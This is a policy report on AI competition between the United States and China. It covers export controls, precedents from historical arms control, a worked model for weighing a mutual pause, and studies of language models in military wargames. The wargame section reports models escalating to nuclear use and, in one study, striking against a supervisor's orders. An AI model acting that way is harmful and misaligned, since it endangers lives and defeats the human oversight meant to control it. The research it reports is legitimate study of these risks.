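Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would protect themselves by dispersing and hardening their data centres. MAIM's designers want data centres to stay exposed to attack and to be in remote places where a strike would kill fewer people. A believer in MAIM could therefore think that a country following Mazarr's advice was preparing a bid for dominance. His plan would also do little to slow the race, since he wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling behind. Frelinger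 and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say outright that they are not trying to restrict the pace of AI.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Reassurance and sabotage become urgent only if states expect AI to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could. The United States and China are only months apart in AI development, but a state that automated its AI research might turn a small lead into an enormous one and then invent weapons faster than other states could respond. They argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that this will not happen.

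In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. He argues that a state could protect its deterrent by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or smuggling bombs into enemy cities. The attacker could not test its plan in real conditions. Even for a country with vastly better conventional forces, it would be dangerous to invade a rival that could still destroy a few of the invader's cities.

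A first strike would have to be extremely reliable to destroy every warhead. If an attacker targets 300 warheads and has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, three survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only about 5%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, there is a 26% chance that at least one survives. Because this calculation assumes independence, it doesn't cover a single flaw that disables the whole command system, which is why Fearon's point about disconnecting those systems matters.

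Delaney adds that even if a decisive advantage made the United States almost certain to win a confrontation with China, the country might still lose cities, trade or the resources it wanted for economic growth. Mazarr doubts that any country would gain a sudden lead. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies.

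The same disagreement exists about economic power. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts the view that rivals will imitate the leader and catch up, as they did with earlier technologies, with the view that AI could let the leader entrench itself permanently. A lasting lead would break that historical pattern. This could happen if AI speeds up its own development, but nobody has shown that the resulting lead could overcome a nuclear arsenal.

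Leaders act on what they believe, however. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on an AI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Mazarr writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts do not currently expect a sudden strategic defeat. If so, China has little reason yet to sabotage American projects.

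### Denying the rival chips

Among the measures that need no agreement between rivals, export controls are the one states already use on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company with half as many chips needs about twice as long to train the same model. The controls have little effect on small battlefield models, which need hardly any chips.

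Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid part of the restriction by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. This suggests that rented chips matter a great deal, but it is one company's forecast, and it is too early to tell how much access Chinese companies will lose under the rule.

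The controls have not left China far behind in released models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. This does not prove the controls failed, because China might have caught up completely without them, and the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese companies can also progress in ways that chip controls do not block. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US security agencies accused six of them of industrial-scale training on the outputs of American models.

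Slowing a rival does not slow the race as a whole. The controls could help if American companies used a longer lead for safety research, as Amodei and others have proposed. If the companies spend the extra time building more capable models, the controls only widen their lead.

The controls may also make China more determined, as the security dilemma would suggest. China can respond by building its own chip industry. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects that China may produce a larger share of the world's computing power over time. He warns that two separate supply chains would make it harder to track chips worldwide and could give both countries less reason to negotiate. In October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports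 amid US rivalry* (2026).

Governments could still offer to ease export controls in return for concessions. Brundage suggests offering advanced chips to countries that accept safety and security standards and let outsiders verify compliance. If a country broke the rules, suppliers could stop sales or switch off the chips remotely. The United States already allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but the two governments did not discuss the controls in their September talks.

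An offer of American chips would lose value as Chinese chips improved, so the United States would get the most in return while its export controls still held China back. But that is when supporters of the controls least want to give them up. Any chips sold would also shorten the time China needed to catch up if it later broke the agreement, so the United States would have reason to insist on location checks and inspections before the chips left the country.

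## What past arms control suggests about military AI

States have tried to limit weapons for centuries, with uneven results, and both supporters and opponents of limits on military AI appeal to that record. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, build on the study of past agreements that they published with CNAS in 2022. They compare attempts from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the treaties of the 2000s, ask which ones changed what states did, and look for what the lasting ones had in common. By their account, a limit is more likely to last if:

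- the weapon adds little military advantage
- it seems especially cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising
- a clear line separates what the limit forbids from what it permits
- states can check whether others comply
- only a few states have to agree

Whether states give up a weapon depends mostly on how much military advantage it offers. Almost every state has given up chemical weapons, but nuclear-armed states keep their nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because no other weapon does the same job. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter little. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. States usually comply with limits because they fear that an enemy will respond to a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who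 studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

### Lasers, bombers and submarines

The parties to the CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them widely, and the ban has held for three decades. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows those that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Armies therefore gave up very little, and CNAS credits the ban's success partly to this narrow scope. The ban also defines the weapon by its purpose, not by technical details that might change. An 1899 declaration on gas had used a technical definition, banning gas only when projectiles released it. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters opened by hand and argued that this was legal. The parties adopted the laser ban by consensus, so the CCW's consensus rule does not prevent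 a ban when no major power wants the weapon.

Limits on bombing cities failed. A 1907 convention forbade attacks on "undefended" towns, but it was unclear what counted as a defence against aircraft. When war began in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany promised President Franklin Roosevelt that they would spare civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw at once, since Poland could hardly retaliate. But Britain and Germany avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities for almost a year. On August 24, 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

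The same two countries never used poison gas against each other in that war, although both had large stocks. CNAS explains the difference with Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies who cannot negotiate need an obvious line they can both settle on. "No gas" is such a line, but "bomb only military targets" is a matter of degree, and a crew using the bombsights of 1940 could break that rule accidentally.

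Limits on submarine warfare failed for another reason. The law of naval war required a warship to warn a merchant vessel and get its crew to safety before sinking it. German submarines at first did so in 1914, but they had to surface to do it, which left them very vulnerable, and Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on any submarine that pursued them. Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. States reaffirmed the old rule in 1930 and 1936, but Germany abandoned it again within weeks of war breaking out in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

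A rule that a human must approve every drone strike could fail in the same way once the enemy jams the radio link. A cap on how long and how widely an autonomous weapon may search is easier to obey in battle, but like the bombing rules, it is a matter of degree.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 to avoid a ruinous building race. It fixed the total tonnage of their large warships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. It had no inspections, but battleships were hard to hide. The treaty left out cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A conference in 1927 failed to extend the limits to these ships, and the powers agreed to extend them only in 1930.

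The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on warships lasted 14 years. Japan resented its smaller share and let them lapse at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States had by then agreed on new limits with an "escalator clause", which raised the ceilings if Japan stayed out. A cap on compute could include a similar clause, so that states could hold back without promising to do so whatever a rival does. A dispute over shares would be harder to avoid, because a cap that preserved the American lead in chips would give China the kind of smaller share that Japan refused to keep accepting.

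### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The closest precedent for a pause on frontier AI is the halt in nuclear testing that began in November 1958, because it interrupted development without taking away existing weapons. The Soviet Union had announced a halt on March 31, days after finishing a large series of tests. This put the United States under heavy political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. That summer, experts meeting in Geneva concluded that a system to detect tests was feasible. President Dwight Eisenhower then announced that American tests would stop on October 31 and invited the Soviet Union to treaty talks, according to TIME's *A Test-Ban Primer*. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first week of the talks, TIME reported, and then stopped too.

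The moratorium rested on public statements alone. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American halt over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to develop compact weapons with less fallout, according to a contemporary TIME report. The negotiators could not agree on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Western powers wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but Moscow feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. This conflict is a clear instance of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. In March 1961 Washington and London offered to accept as few as 12 inspections in each nuclear state instead of 20, and 19 control posts on Soviet territory instead of 21, according to Australian prime minister Robert Menzies's *Statement by the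 Prime Minister*.

These concessions did not settle the inspection dispute, and on August 31, 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume testing, as Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) recounts. The Soviet Union began the next day, and by the end of October it had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President John F. Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

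The episode offers some encouragement for an AI pause. Two hostile states stopped testing within months and without a treaty, and the halt lasted 34 months, much longer than the 18.9 months that an AI pause lasts in Gan's model. But the halt did not slow the arms build-up. Factories kept producing designs that had already passed their tests, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. Armies could likewise keep deploying existing models more widely during a training pause. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

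Violations of an AI pause would also be harder to detect than violations of the moratorium. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produced shock waves and fallout, so Washington knew at once when the Soviet Union resumed testing. A secret training run gives no such signal, and a state could prepare for one openly by buying chips and improving its training methods. In 1963 the two powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from outside, but they did not ban underground tests. A comparable agreement on AI would cover only training runs large enough for outsiders to notice.

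### Multiple warheads and biological weapons

Around 1970, missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, seemed a good candidate for a ban. They give an advantage to whoever fires first, because one missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. Only two states were close to having them, and each could watch the other's flight tests. But the United States had begun testing in August 1968, 15 months before arms talks with the Soviet Union opened. In 1970 the United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union had not yet tested, and it proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing. That would have allowed it to catch up.

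The United States started deploying missiles with multiple warheads in June 1970, and the Soviet Union followed within about five years. The 1972 agreement between them froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads, so the 550 American Minuteman III missiles could carry 1,650 warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks for the United States, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of putting multiple warheads on each missile.

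The attempt failed mainly because it came too late. A ban on testing would have been easy to check before the tests were complete, but afterwards each side would have had to look inside the other's missiles. Autonomous weapons have passed this point, since armies have tested the software in combat and can copy it without being seen. Frontier AI has not passed it in the same way, because each new generation of models still needs a large training run.

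The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than any of these limits by banning the development, production and stockpiling of a whole class of weapons. It is still in force, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. CNAS notes that the Soviet Union was already building its second-generation biological weapons programme when it signed, and that the work continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the full scale of the programme emerged only after a leading scientist defected in 1989.

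CNAS still classes the convention as generally successful, since most states have complied. That judgement is fair for the spread of biological weapons, but not for the superpower rivalry, in which one side cheated for about 20 years. The United States could tolerate the cheating because it had given up its own programme in 1969, before the treaty, and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. A state that paused frontier AI while its rival secretly carried on might have no comparable protection.

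### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty to limit the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It took effect in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. It also provided for 18 inspections a year and two data exchanges, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

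New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for another year, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials wanted a new agreement to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and said the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. In late September, the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In their Shenzhen declaration in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a nuclear dialogue but set no timetable for it, and they announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from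 unprecedented summit*).

Tacit restraint has partly replaced the treaty. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament in February that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. But satellites can count silos much more easily than the warheads inside each missile. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the US Senate that Russia could add warheads faster if both countries abandoned the limits.

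Concern about countries outside an agreement has weakened earlier treaties too. Concern about Chinese missiles helped to undermine the INF Treaty, and fear of North Korean and Iranian missiles led the United States to leave the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Only two states currently lead in frontier AI, so an agreement would be easiest to reach now, but it would come under the same strain if other countries learned to train comparable models.

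### Four AI targets against the factors

The grades below are this report's judgments about how Lamberth and Scharre's factors apply to four possible limits. Lamberth and Scharre do not grade particular uses of AI. "Helps" means that a factor makes a lasting limit more likely.

| Target of the limit | Little military advantage | Cruel or destabilising | Clear line | Can be checked | Few states needed |
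|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Hinders | Hinders |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Hinders | Helps |
| AI decision support | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |
| Frontier training | Hinders | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Helps |

An army that gave up anti-personnel autonomous weapons could still send autonomous drones against tanks and let human operators attack soldiers, but it would lose a way to hit infantry when the enemy jams its radios. Many governments find it repugnant for a machine to select a person to kill. The landmine treaty is a model for this distinction between targets, because it bans mines that a person sets off but permits those that a vehicle sets off. The main difficulty is verifying compliance. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could ban all small armed drones, however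 simple their software, since inspectors can see a drone but not its code. But this wider ban would be harder for Russia and Ukraine to accept, because they depend on small armed drones of every kind. Many states and armed groups can also build such drones from commercial parts.

**AI in nuclear launch decisions.** Few leaders want a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and a mistake could destroy both sides. Only nine states have these weapons, so few would need to agree. A limit is easy to define for the launch order but harder to define for the warning systems that inform it. Lamberth and Scharre note that a rival probably could not observe whether a state was complying. This matters less than for other limits, because a state benefits from keeping the launch decision with humans whatever its rival does.

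**AI decision support.** Armies value software such as Maven, and most of it looks harmless. No obvious line separates a program that sorts images from one that recommends targets. CNAS compares a ban on all military AI to a 19th-century pledge of "no industrialization", which would have left unclear whether soldiers could travel by train. Nearly every modern army will use such software, and outsiders cannot see it.

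The potential military and economic advantage from training frontier models is enormous, which counts heavily against a limit. Whether the technology seems destabilising to a government depends on whether it believes the warnings about superintelligence. A ceiling on computing operations is clear but quickly becomes outdated. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a result that needed 16 times the permitted compute when the ceiling was set would be possible within it three years later. An 1868 declaration against exploding bullets had the same weakness. It banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams, but armies now routinely fire grenades lighter than that. In a limit's favour, large data centres are easier to check than software, and few states can build the most capable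 models.

Adding up the grades would mislead, because one factor can outweigh the rest. For example, the laser ban has no inspectors but survives because armies have little use for the weapon. By this reasoning, a rule on nuclear launch has the best prospects and a limit on decision support has the worst. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably resemble the landmine treaty, which has many members but lacks the main military powers. A limit on frontier training would depend on whether the United States and China came to fear the technology more than they wanted it.

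### How much the record can prove

The 2022 CNAS table of past attempts has more than 40 entries. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so the table averages fewer than two cases per combination. The cases are also not independent, since the landmine ban helped produce the ban on cluster munitions. And researchers judge some factors with hindsight. Gas looked like a possible war-winning weapon in 1915 but a poor one by 1939, so a theory that attributes restraint to gas's low military value depends partly on evidence of how it had performed.

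Famous cases are also overrepresented. The table lists only six outright failures and omits both the test moratorium and the attempt to stop multiple-warhead missiles. Proposals that never reached a conference leave even less trace, which makes arms control look more successful than it was. Tacit restraint has the opposite effect, because a state that quietly drops a weapon signs no agreement for historians to count. The table's verdicts also go out of date. In 2022 it classed the treaties on nuclear weapon numbers, including New START, as successful.

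Advocates on either side can choose the analogy that suits them. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite lasers and landmines, while sceptics cite submarines, or the medieval popes who failed to ban the crossbow. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has argued that the laser ban is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. An analogy is useful only if the causes of the earlier result are also present in the new case. Drones resemble submarines because obeying the rule can make the weapon ineffective, but they have little in common with blinding lasers, which armies could easily do without.

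Supporters of AI limits reply that nuclear agreements also looked impossible before governments made them. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many experts expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades. Today there are nine. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections as spying in 1961 but accepted them for its intermediate-range missiles in 1987. These examples are good reason to distrust anyone who is certain AI agreements cannot happen. But they were selected from the successes, and a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, which also looked difficult, never took effect.

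The nuclear comparison also suits some kinds of AI better than others. CNAS attributes the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success partly to the difficulty of building a bomb. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to restrict exports of missiles and large drones, has struggled because so many countries learned to make drones themselves. Frontier training is closer to bomb-making because it needs scarce chips and vast amounts of electricity, whereas targeting software that runs on a cheap computer would be easier for many countries to develop themselves, as drones were.

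## How governments and analysts weigh restraint against falling behind

Past arms control suggests which limits tend to last, but a government still has to judge each new proposal. Its advisers compare the expected harm of racing, including accidents and unintended wars, with the expected harm of holding back while the rival secretly continues.

### Six estimates and a worked case

Most of these comparisons depend on six estimates:

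- the size of the lead, in months of progress
- the speed at which a cheating rival would catch up
- the chance that the rival cheats
- the chance that inspectors or spies notice in time
- the risk of a serious accident if both sides race
- the value of the capability that a state gives up by holding back

Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B and is considering a mutual pause. A rates a serious AI accident as a loss of 100, falling behind B as a loss of 40, and going without the paused capability as a loss of 3. If both states race, A expects a 10% chance of an accident and a 10% chance that B overtakes it, so its expected loss is 10 + 4, or 14.

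If A pauses, it loses 3 whatever B does, and there is no accident risk if B honours the pause. But A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will cheat. If B cheats, it gains half a month on A every month and draws level after 12 months. A's inspectors have a 10% chance of catching the violation each month, or a 71.8% chance of catching it within the 12 months. If they catch it, both states race and A expects to lose 14. If they miss it, A loses 40 by falling behind and another 10 because B's project carries the same accident risk. A's expected loss from pausing is 3 + 0.4 × (0.718 × 14 + 0.282 × 50), or 12.7. This is slightly less than the 14 it expects to lose by racing, so A should pause.

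| Estimate | Value used | Racing becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B cheats | 40% | above 45.5% |
| Accident risk in a race | 10% | below 7.8% |
| Monthly chance of detection | 10% | below 7.8% |
| Months B needs to catch up (lead divided by speed) | 12 | below 9.3 |
| Loss from the forgone capability | 3 | above 4.3 |
| Loss from falling behind | 40 | above 72 |

A smaller proportional change in the estimated chance of cheating would reverse the answer than in any other estimate. No intelligence agency can tell a 40% chance that a foreign government will cheat from a 46% chance, so arithmetic cannot settle a case this close. It is more useful for finding out which estimates two advisers disagree about.

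A small lead raises A's expected loss from both pausing and racing. If A were only three months ahead, B would need six months to catch up, and the expected loss from pausing would rise to 16.3, which favours racing. But a narrow lead is also harder to keep in a race. If B's chance of overtaking A were 25% rather than 10%, the expected loss would be 20 from racing and 17.4 from pausing, so A should pause.

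The probabilities are the weakest part of the method. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by American and Chinese researchers, Brookings fellow Melanie Sisson observes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely AI is to cause a military crisis. She describes two substitutes. Governments could count the foreseeable ways each type of system might start a crisis, or deal first with the systems closest to deployment. Both have gaps, because nobody can foresee every scenario and an immature technology can advance suddenly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, replying in the same publication, would start with mature systems and keep watching the others.

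### Crises simulated with language models

No great powers have fought a war started by AI, so researchers have looked for evidence in simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each model could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

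In a 2025 test of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), however, added two simple, non-technical safeguards to the earlier wargame design and substantially reduced escalation. If such safeguards work outside the laboratory, part of the danger comes from careless use, which an army could correct without an agreement with its rivals.

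In the most widely reported study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but none did in 329 turns.

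Two of Payne's findings bear on the danger of haste. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap. The simulation also occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model that this was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser step, which an accident escalated.

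*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study than Payne's, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The share of answers that involved either threatening or using them ranged from 8% to 23%. The results probably differ in large part because Payne's models played long games that one side had to lose, while these models answered single questions.

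Jensen and colleagues also tested language models on arms control. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in more than half of their answers. But the models could only accept or refuse. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

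The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer five times in a row to only 43% of the crisis questions. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models decided the last round of a contest in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

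### Why the models escalate, and how people compare

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less writing covers how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of the games cause the escalation instead. In their own wargame, two nuclear-armed states found ways out of a border crisis, and did so again after one received new tactical weapons. Nuclear war followed only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge they cannot tell which explanation is right. The answer matters for policy because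 developers would have to correct a bias in the models, whereas an army can change the goals it gives them.

A few studies compare language models with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams for a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams wrote rules for a new AI weapon, which then misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers ran the same game separately with three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The two newer models were more likely than the experts to let the weapon pick targets automatically. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

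Lamparth and colleagues told some human teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference measurably changed the teams' recommendations. With only about 12 teams for each combination, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But if real advisers pay as little attention to reliability as these teams appeared to, they will underestimate the risk of fielding poorly tested systems.

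*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, reports the opposite pattern in a single Taiwan exercise. The human team kept escalating and signalling that it would confront China, while the AI team played defensively. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés faced an AI opponent in an Arctic crisis, and Russia specialists who had not played judged how closely the AI's conduct resembled Russian practice. Games in which models play only each other lack this outside check.

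Other games simulate the race itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which people play governments and AI companies. Races developed between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Powerful players were tempted to see AI as a race and to neglect dangers they could only tackle together.

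None of these exercises can supply the accident risk in the worked case. Even if a model uses nuclear weapons in most of its games, that does not show that an AI race makes nuclear war likely, because people would still make the decision and no experiment compared a world with an AI race to one with restraint. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would fight. League and Dawson partly disagree, because people and AI may make future decisions together. The exercises do show that these models' advice can change with the language used, a deadline or a second attempt. That is a good reason to test such systems before commanders use them, but a weaker reason to halt their development. Researchers could study the effects of restraint more directly by simulating the same crisis with and without a particular limit, such as a hotline or a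 rule against attacking nuclear command systems.

### How governments explain their positions

In early November 2026, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In the worked case, a lead is one of several things to weigh, whereas Trump's condition comes closer to a requirement that any limit must meet first.

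Some American analysts try to satisfy that condition. Before the Beijing summit in May, CNAS (2026) suggested that talks on AI in nuclear operations would show American strength in pursuit of a "decent peace", a phrase from the Pentagon's strategy. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal to extend the US-China principle of human control over nuclear use to other nuclear powers. This would require little of most of them, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already said in some form that humans will keep control of such decisions, as Jensen and colleagues note.

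China's officials describe military AI as both dangerous and necessary. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, telling a UN meeting in June that military AI could cause miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. Three months later Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had taken a key role on the battlefield. Beijing also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, a position that would rule out American chip controls as a form of restraint.

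The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control follows the logic of the security dilemma. According to Arms Control Today, the government blames the United States in the paper for strengthening its nuclear forces and presents China's improvements in early warning and command systems as a response. It does not acknowledge China's own large nuclear build-up. A rival state would find little in the paper to make it think cheating was less likely.

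In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that went further than earlier official writing. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it is some evidence that Chinese leaders could come to see superintelligence as a shared danger, a belief that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

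Foreign Minister Lavrov has said Russia will respect the old nuclear warhead limits only as long as the United States does. On AI, President Putin said in November 2025 that Russia could not accept dependence on foreign models, and Russian diplomats have resisted new law on autonomous weapons. Russia is well behind in frontier AI, so it would lose little from a pause there, but it would lose much more from limits on cheap battlefield systems while it is fighting in Ukraine.

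Britain has proposed the broadest statement of principle. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would cap what states may build. Britain has no lead in frontier models to protect, so it would share the benefits of American and Chinese restraint while giving up less than either country.

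### The sceptical case and the replies

The fullest recent argument against all such limits is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They want the United States to deny China advanced AI technology and develop its own "as quickly as possible". They disclose that Claude wrote most of their section on the current state of AI, and that the section's ideas and structure came from a conversation between Claude and one of them. Their case has three main premises.

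Dodge and Hochberg argue first that AI is an input to national power, not a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no visible change for anyone to inspect. In a longer version for the institute's journal, they add an example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. They found the letter unclear about whether it covered the models themselves or only their use. If a government struggles to write such a rule for a company at home, a treaty with an adversary would be even harder to write.

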